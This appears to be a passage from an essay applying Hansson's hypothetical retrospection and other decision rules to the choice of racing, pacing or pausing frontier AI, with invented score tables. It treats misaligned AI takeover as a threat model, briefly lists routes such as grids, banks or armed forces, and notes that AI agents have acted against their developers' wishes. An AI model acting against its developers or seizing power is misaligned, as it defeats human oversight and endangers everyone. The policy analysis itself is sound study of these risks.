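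Her answer would be much better if she had fixed a point at which development would stop. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model fails. Anthropic's experience shows that many tests will be inconclusive, so she would also have to decide in advance how to respond to unclear results. She could require companies to finish the safety studies on one model before they train a more powerful one. Under that rule, the results of Anthropic's biology trial could have come out while the model it tested was still at the frontier. The rule would also give her a reason for choosing a particular speed, which she would not have if she simply chose "half as fast."

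If China wins instead, she can say that America's large lead in computing power left room to slow down. She would also have to answer for what companies did with discoveries they weren't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a limit on training, researchers would keep finding better methods, and a rival could steal the unused ones. So she would have to restrict that research or guard it very well.

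She also needs a plan in case China refuses to slow down. She should slow down only as far as the lead allows, offer to go further if China does the same, and announce in advance how small the lead must become before she speeds up. If she planned to return to full speed instead, any rival could cancel the slowdown by refusing to join it, and her policy would amount to continuing. Leavy would presumably still call the limited slowdown a gift to China, but it would be small and reversible.

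In the future where AI would have been safe all along, pacing at half speed means that five years of progress takes ten. The widower loses as much as he would from a five-year pause at the start, although pacing looks gentler because cures keep arriving. Nobody has to vote for the five-year delay, so a pacing law needs an expiry date as much as a pause does.

Some supporters of pacing deny that it would delay anything. Rao (2026) sums this up in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with the slogan "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This is partly right, because accidents cause delays, and Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But under Dean and Larsen's 20% cap, companies would do research at roughly 55% of their former speed (√(20 ÷ 66) ≈ 0.55), or about six and a half months' work in a year. A racer would have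 to lose more than five months a year to accidents before steady work was as fast. OpenAI's setbacks have delayed it by weeks to months. The slogan may be true of a mild slowdown, or if a serious accident led to a long ban.

Even after a safe transition, the president still has to give the reasons she had in 2027, and luck doesn't count in her favour. Critics may also say that the rules mainly protected the companies that helped write them. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise them if they hinder the company. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be right. But Hansson counts intentions as part of what happened, so if two companies ended up owning most of the economy, the president would want to be able to show that someone other than those companies had set the limits.

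So pacing needs a stopping point fixed in advance, outsiders who can enforce it, a plan for using the extra time, and a plan for rivals who refuse to take part. The two companies' proposals include some of these.

| What pacing needs | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A stopping point fixed in advance | A legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Capability thresholds, with the first not yet set |
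| Outside checks | Embedded evaluators, already working at Anthropic | Nobody named |
| A use for the time | Alignment research and public debate | Better safeguards before each threshold |
| A plan if rivals refuse | Export controls, and talks with China | No penalty named |

Given what people know in December 2026, a president who turned Amodei's plan into law and filled its gaps could probably defend that choice in all four futures, but a company that merely announced it was pacing could not.

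### Too slow and too fast at once

A compromise on AI could fail in the same way as half a course of antibiotics. A doctor who can't decide between a full course and none shouldn't prescribe half, because the patient might get the side effects and keep the infection.

Suppose researchers need S months of extra time to make the next systems safe, and the United States can slow down by at most L months before China overtakes it. If S is 6 and L is 12, any delay between 6 and 12 months is long enough for safety and short enough to keep the lead. But if S is 24 and L is 12, no delay achieves both. A president who raced could not defend that choice after an AI takeover, and one who delayed by 24 months could not defend hers after a Chinese victory. One who compromised on 18 months could not defend her choice in either future, because she would have given up the lead without finishing the safety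 work.

Even so, the compromise might be the right choice. Under the fallback rule, being somewhat wrong in two futures is better than being terribly wrong in one. If each month of research removes some of the danger, as Amodei seems to assume, then 18 months would remove a good part of it, and she could tell the survivors so. But if safety depends on one discovery that takes 24 months, or if the companies spend the 18 months on other things, her choice would not reduce the danger. It would then be about as hard to defend as the racer's after a takeover, and harder after a Chinese victory.

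As of December 2026, nobody knows L or S, but people can change both. A reliable agreement with China would raise L, because China would be slowing down too. Better tests would lower S. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, urged people to build the tools for pacing "before we need them". Governments and companies could start developing inspection methods and tests now, while they still debate whether to slow down.

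## Where the method gives no verdict

A president who turned a pacing plan into law and filled its gaps might be able to defend her choice in every future. But suppose she can't fill them, because Congress will only pass a pacing law with no stopping point and China hasn't decided whether it would join a pause. Every option then has a future in which she couldn't fully defend her choice, so she has to use the fallback rule and choose the option whose highest degree of unacceptability is lowest.

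### An invented example

The table below uses invented figures to show how the rule works. Each cell gives the score f, from 0 to 10, followed by the probability of that future if she chooses that option. The pause in this example is long.

| Option | Misaligned takeover | Adversary dominance | Lost benefits | Safe transition | Highest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 9 (20%) | 2 (10%) | 0 (5%) | 0 (65%) | 9 |
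| Continuing | 8 (17%) | 2 (16%) | 0 (5%) | 0 (62%) | 8 |
| Pacing | 5 (10%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (15%) | 0 (60%) | 5 |
| Pausing | 1 (5%) | 7 (20%) | 6 (50%) | 0 (25%) | 7 |

The rule picks pacing because its number in the last column, 5, is the lowest. Yet pacing leaves her with something to answer for in three of the four futures, and racing in only two.

The probabilities are there for comparison with other rules. Hansson's scores already take probability into account, so multiplying the two would count it twice.

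A better pause would change the verdict. If China agreed to join, inspectors could search for hidden data centres, and the pause expired after a year unless the leaders renewed it, she would have better answers for people living under a victorious rival and for the widower whose wife died waiting for a cure. If the 7 and the 6 both fell to 4, pausing would have the lowest maximum and the rule would pick it. Lowering only one wouldn't be enough, since the other would still be above pacing's 5. Even if she distrusts the numbers, she learns that a pause needs both good inspections and an expiry date before it can beat pacing.

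### Expected value and maximin

To calculate expected values, she has to say how good or bad each outcome is. Let a takeover be worth −1,000, adversary dominance −200, lost benefits −20 and a safe transition +100. For racing, the sum is

(0.20 × −1,000) + (0.10 × −200) + (0.05 × −20) + (0.65 × 100) = −156.

Continuing has an expected value of −141, pacing −73 and pausing −75. Pacing comes out best by only two points on a scale from −1,000 to 100. If the probability of a takeover after a pause were 4% instead of 5%, and that of a safe transition one point higher, pausing would come out best at −64. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to the nearest percentage point. The value of a takeover is just as uncertain. If it were −10,000 instead of −1,000, pausing would come to −525 and pacing to −973.

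It is also unclear why she should trust an average when she will make the choice only once. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts that a single risky decision can belong to a large group in which good and bad luck roughly cancel out. A larger group can absorb a larger catastrophe. But some losses, such as a nuclear war, are too large to cancel out even if people made every decision in the world by expected value. A takeover would surely be too large as well.

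Hansson adds that the way officials group decisions can affect the result. They may give the protection of workers from radiation a different priority depending on whether they treat it as a radiation problem or a workplace problem. The same could happen to a pause. A health department would compare it with other ways of saving patients, while a defence department would compare it with other ways of preventing a catastrophe.

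Maximin ties all four of her options, because the worst outcome of each is a takeover, worth −1,000. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) describes a compromise rule that takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. This rule also ties all four, because every option can end in a safe transition as well.

Hansson's rule avoids the tie because, after the same takeover, a president who raced has far more to answer for than one who paused.

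### The computer version

The program that Kolker and colleagues wrote works by setting up an argument between the options. For every way an action could turn out, it starts with the claim that the action was acceptable. It then checks that claim against each possible outcome of the other actions, using two questions:

- Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
- Was this action more likely than the other to violate the principle in the first place?

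If both answers are yes, the decision-maker should have chosen differently and could have known it. Kolker and colleagues call this negative retrospection. If the second answer is no, she has a defence, because she took the better chance and was unlucky.

The program looks for an action that never leads to negative retrospection. When there isn't one, it chooses the action with the lowest total probability of negative retrospection. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability the action's non-acceptability.

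The main example in the earlier paper is a university library whose software can recommend a book to a student who has started revising the night before a test. The software has found that everyone else on her course borrowed the book. A recommendation raises her chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it uses other students' data without their consent. If passing is all that matters, the software recommends the book. If it must also obey a rule against misusing data, neither action is free of negative retrospection. Recommending the book breaks the rule in every outcome, while not recommending it has a 70% chance of ending in a failure that the recommendation might have prevented. The software therefore doesn't recommend the book, because the probability of negative retrospection is 70% rather than 100%.

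One could imitate this in the invented example by counting every score above zero as negative retrospection and adding up the probabilities. Racing would then come to 30% (20% for a takeover and 10% for adversary dominance), continuing to 33%, pacing to 40% and pausing to 75%. Racing would be chosen for its lowest total, even though it has the highest score in the table, because the count treats the racer's 9 after a takeover as no worse than the pacer's 2 after a delayed cure. Betz cites Martin Peterson, who showed more generally that minimising the probability of harm causes problems when some harms are worse than others.

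But this shortcut isn't fair to the program, which asks more than whether a score is above zero. An objection to an outcome succeeds only if some other option did better and had prospects at least as good. The verdict therefore depends on which principles the program applies:

- If its only principle is to prefer outcomes of higher value, it picks pacing. Pacing has the highest expected value, so no objection to it can succeed. Racing has a 35% probability of negative retrospection, continuing 38% and pausing 75%.
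- If its only principle is a ban on causing a takeover, it picks pausing, which makes a takeover least likely.
- If it applies both principles, no option is free of negative retrospection. It picks pacing, at 10%.

The first of these results shows a weakness. When everything is measured on a single scale of value, the program always agrees with expected value, because nobody can object to the option with the best prospects, so it is just as sensitive to small changes in the numbers. If lost benefits were worth −10 instead of −20, pausing would come to −70 and pacing to −71.5. Pausing would go from a 75% probability of negative retrospection to none, and pacing from none to 40%. A small revision to a guess would move the president from blameless to badly at fault. Hansson wanted a method whose verdicts people could stand by after a disaster, but this verdict might change if someone else estimated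 the values.

Kolker and colleagues also acknowledge that the program evaluates each future only from its end. It would therefore leave out the viewpoint shortly before extinction, when the president still has people to answer to.

Here are the results together. A lower number is better in the first four rows, and a higher one in the last two.

| Rule | Racing | Continuing | Pacing | Pausing | Choice |
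|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansson's fallback rule | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 | Pacing |
| Probability of any score above zero | 30% | 33% | 40% | 75% | Racing |
| Computer version, value only | 35% | 38% | 0% | 75% | Pacing |
| Computer version, takeover ban only | 20% | 17% | 10% | 0% | Pausing |
| Expected value | −156 | −141 | −73 | −75 | Pacing, narrowly |
| Maximin | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | None |

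This sort of disagreement also arises outside AI. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2025) considers a government that must choose between a full, partial or no lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic, but is unsure which of three moral theories is right. He applies six decision rules to the same invented figures. Two favour a full lockdown, two a partial one and one no lockdown, while the sixth doesn't determine whether to choose a full lockdown or none. Van de Poel concludes that a government should deliberate about the moral reasons themselves, partly because a formula's highest score is a poor explanation to give people whose schools and shops have been closed.

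### If only past information counts

Under the information constraint, the president answers only for what she knew when she decided. She had the same knowledge and the same reasons for racing whatever happened next, so it is odd that racing scores 9 in the example after a takeover and 0 after a safe transition.

Hansson considers a closely related objection, that the exercise adds nothing because the decision-maker could judge the options directly. He replies that imagining the future makes her reflect more seriously, much as considering the decision from the point of view of the other people it affects would.

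Hypothetical retrospection can help people notice that they have given a risk too little weight, which is a good reason to do it. A surgeon who meets a patient's children before an operation may learn no new medical facts but realize that she had been treating a 5% risk of death too lightly. This doesn't explain why the correct score for a decision should vary with its outcome, though, because if the surgeon was wrong to operate, she was wrong whether or not the patient survived.

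We can make sense of the varying scores by treating each as the strength of the complaint that people in that future would have. They can complain after a takeover that the president gambled with their lives, or after a Chinese victory that she gave up the lead. She has the same information in both cases but needs a different answer for each group. The zero for racing after a safe transition then means only that nobody has suffered a loss to complain about, not that a president who raced and got lucky decided well.

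Hansson suggests another reason in a footnote. When an accident happens that people thought was highly improbable, they have a reason to reconsider whether they were justified in thinking so. After the takeover, investigators might find a memo from 2026 in which an engineer predicted the failure. Such a memo would have been in the files before the takeover, so the president can ask in advance what an investigation would find and send somebody to look for it.

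A critic might still insist that a decision is equally wrong in every future. Each option's highest score would then apply in all four futures, giving racing 9, continuing 8, pacing 5 and pausing 7. Pacing would still win under Hansson's rule. But under the rule that counted any score above zero, all four options would now tie at 100%. Racing won under that rule before only because it scored zero in the futures where it did not end badly.

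### Who fills in the scores

Like the clinic's managers, the president has to rank very different kinds of wrongdoing, and she cannot measure which is worse. In the example, she decided that approaching a takeover at half speed (5) was less serious than letting people die during a long pause (6). If she had ranked them the other way round, the improved inspections alone might have been enough to make pausing win.

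Van de Poel finds a similar difficulty when a decision-maker applies maximin to several moral theories. To find the least bad worst case, she has to compare how bad outcomes are according to different theories, and van de Poel doubts that such comparisons always make sense. A government or a coalition has a harder task than one person comparing her own judgements, because it has to compare the judgements of people who disagree.

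The next table gives the highest score for each option according to four people. These figures are invented too.

| Who fills in the scores | Racing | Continuing | Pacing | Pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president in the example | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 | Pacing |
| Someone who thinks a lasting dictatorship is as bad as extinction | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Continuing |
| Someone who gives great weight to future generations | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | Pausing |
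| Someone with good reason to think a takeover very improbable | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Racing or continuing |

All four follow Hansson's procedure correctly. The last person disagrees with the president about a fact, and better safety research might resolve that disagreement. But no test of an AI system could settle the disagreement about dictatorship and extinction.

Van de Poel suggests adapting hypothetical retrospection for people who are unsure of their own values. The decision-maker would judge each future by several moral theories, not only by her present values, and try to avoid futures that are unacceptable under even one credible theory. This cautious policy makes every option harder to defend. If the president adopted the highest score whenever she and the next two people in the table disagreed, racing and pausing would score 10, and continuing and pacing would tie at 9, leaving her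 with two tied options that both look terrible. Van de Poel concedes that there may be no acceptable choice, or more than one.

She could do better by asking each person what they would need to lower a score. The person who fears a dictatorship gives pacing a 9 because a rival might win. A law that lifted the speed limit whenever the American lead fell below a fixed number of months might lower that score to 6. If it did, that person and the president would both rank pacing first, though they would still disagree about how bad a dictatorship is.

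### Dividing up the futures

The table has one column for "misaligned takeover", but it could be split into ten, since AI systems might seize power through the electricity grid, the banks, the armed forces, a new virus or other routes. Suppose the racer lists ten routes and gives each a 2% probability. After a takeover through the banks, she can say that this route was very unlikely, and she has a similar excuse for each of the others. If that excuse lowers the score for each route to 3, and people who continue or pace get the same benefit, racing and continuing now have a maximum of 3. Pacing still has a 4 for adversary dominance, so the rule picks racing or continuing, even though the only change was to list takeover as ten outcomes instead of one.

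She can't excuse herself by saying that the particular route to takeover was unlikely, just as someone who leaves a toddler alone beside a busy road can't defend himself by saying that a particular van was unlikely to come along. The survivors' complaint is that she exposed them to a 20% risk of a takeover, and they would have the same complaint whichever route it took. So she should judge each route by the combined probability of all the futures in which people would have that complaint.

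Dividing a future can also raise the highest score. The pacer's 5 after a takeover might be a rough average of two different cases. If the companies spent the extra time on safety research that failed, the score might be 3. If they spent it preparing new products and the president never checked, the score might be 8. Once she scores these cases separately, pacing has a maximum of 8 and the rule picks pausing.

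This division is legitimate because she would have a good answer in one case and a poor one in the other, and merging the cases hid the poor answer. It also shows her how to improve the option, since a pacing law that made companies report how they used the time would remove much of the second case. A reasonable policy is to divide a future only when its parts call for different defences. She should also divide it the same way for every option, or she could make any option look better by describing its dangers in more detail.

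Van de Poel discusses the rule of following whichever moral theory one finds most credible. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism a 20% chance of being right and splits the remaining 80% equally among ten duty-based theories, which all agree with one another and disagree with utilitarianism. She would follow utilitarianism, because each of the others has only an 8% chance. A president who looked only at the single most probable future could make the same mistake.

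Adding up probabilities avoids this problem, since ten routes at 2% still total 20%. But the total can change if some of the parts are excusable. In the example, pausing had a 50% probability of lost benefits. If four-fifths of that came from short delays that the president could fully defend, the probability of a score above zero would fall from 75% to 35%, and pausing would rank above pacing.

### Remote possibilities

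People can also invent new futures. An opponent of pausing might say that a large asteroid could be on its way, and that only a superintelligence could deflect it in time. If humanity died because the leaders paused, their decision would look dreadful. The method doesn't settle whether pausing should get a 10 because of this imagined future.

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument: A can lead to B, B would be terrible, so nobody should do A. In the positive version, A can lead to something wonderful. Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, whose critics feared self-replicating machines and whose enthusiasts expected it to revive frozen corpses. He noticed that each side recognised how speculative the other's predictions were but tended to forget that its own were speculative too.

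Such arguments aren't always bad. Imagine a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously put it down. He loses nothing by doing so, and nobody can offer an equally alarming reason for pulling the trigger.

People can produce an unlimited number of arguments from mere possibility. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. If each option is judged by its hardest future, an imaginative critic could give every option a 10. Hansson's scores should already be low for improbable events, but scoring them that way requires some idea of their probability, and for a mere possibility there often isn't one.

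Hansson therefore proposes two tests. One, the test of alternative effects, is whether A could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. For example, critics feared that nanotechnology would produce insect-sized flying robots for military attacks. But such robots could also gather intelligence, and governments that knew more about one another might be less likely to go to war. The asteroid argument fails this test because an AI that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and nobody has shown that the first outcome is more plausible.

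When someone objects that A might lead to B, the test of alternative causes is whether B could happen just as plausibly without A. Some people objected to nanotechnology because it might widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Hansson replies that any useful new technology might do that, including whatever people developed instead. In the AI debate, it isn't enough to say that a pause could lead to war, because a race could lead to war too. An opponent of a pause has a much better argument if they can explain how a particular treaty clause would commit the treaty's members to bombing a data centre, because that objection is specific to the treaty.

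The second test applies to possible benefits as well as possible harms. Hansson's example is the claim that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination. Until somebody outlines how, this is at most a reason to support technology in general, since biotechnology might do it first. Likewise, someone who says that frontier AI could cure a disease should explain why a specialised medical system couldn't. If they can, the families of people who died of the disease during a pause have a stronger complaint.

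The tests give no reason to dismiss the takeover itself. A takeover could also happen after a pause, but the test of alternative causes would dismiss it only if it were at least as plausible after a pause as after a race. There is evidence that it is less plausible after a pause. AI agents have already acted against their developers' wishes, and racing leaves less time to find out why. A sceptic can dispute that evidence, but imagining another disaster doesn't answer it.

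Hansson also mentions some signs that an uncertain danger is serious: it is new, it has no limits in space or time, or it interferes with a complex system that is in balance. A takeover by superintelligent systems would be new, worldwide and possibly permanent, so the president has reason to take it seriously before anyone estimates its probability. The same is true of a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to stay in power. She can use these signs to decide that both belong in the table and the asteroid probably doesn't, but not to decide which of the two is worse.

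Betz regards symmetry arguments like Hansson's as weak and preliminary, because more detailed considerations will make them obsolete. That seems right, and it is a reason to use them early, when the president is deciding which futures to include as columns. Betz also notes that Hansson's earlier work stressed how much the line between the possible and the impossible can influence a decision, as much as the choice of rule can. In the example, an asteroid column with a 10 for pausing would have outweighed every improvement to the inspections.

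Thinking about far-fetched futures also takes up attention. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that speculation about brain technology has distracted ethicists from problems that matter to patient care. Similarly, a president who spent an afternoon considering asteroids might have no time left to ask who would inspect the data centres.

### When every option passes

So far the president's problem has been that every option fails, but they could also all pass. Hansson holds that uncertainty generally widens the range of permissible choices, and much about AI is uncertain. If that uncertainty excused her completely, every option would score zero and all of them would be permissible.

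How much would it have to excuse? Suppose that uncertainty takes the same number of points off every score in the original table, with zero as the minimum. The options become fully defensible in this order:

| Points that uncertainty takes off | Options that pass |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | None |
| 5 or 6 | Pacing |
| 7 | Pacing and pausing |
| 8 | Pacing, pausing and continuing |
| 9 or more | All four |

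A small allowance for uncertainty doesn't change the result, because the fallback rule still selects pacing. A moderate allowance makes pacing fully defensible, but not the other options. Only a very large allowance would permit racing, and it would also permit a long pause that let a rival win. So someone who defends racing by appealing to general uncertainty can't also condemn those who pause as naive about China.

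When several options pass, Hansson leaves the choice among them open. That is reasonable for a small decision such as choosing a theatre ticket, but a president choosing the pace of AI would still want to know which option was best. To find out, she would have to go beyond Hansson's basic rule, perhaps by comparing the expected benefits of the options that passed.

Taking the same number of points off every score is also unrealistic. A president who paused could have done little about a secret project that good inspectors missed, so uncertainty might take off most of the 7. A president who raced could have reduced her uncertainty by waiting, so uncertainty might take only one or two points off the 9, and racing would still fail.
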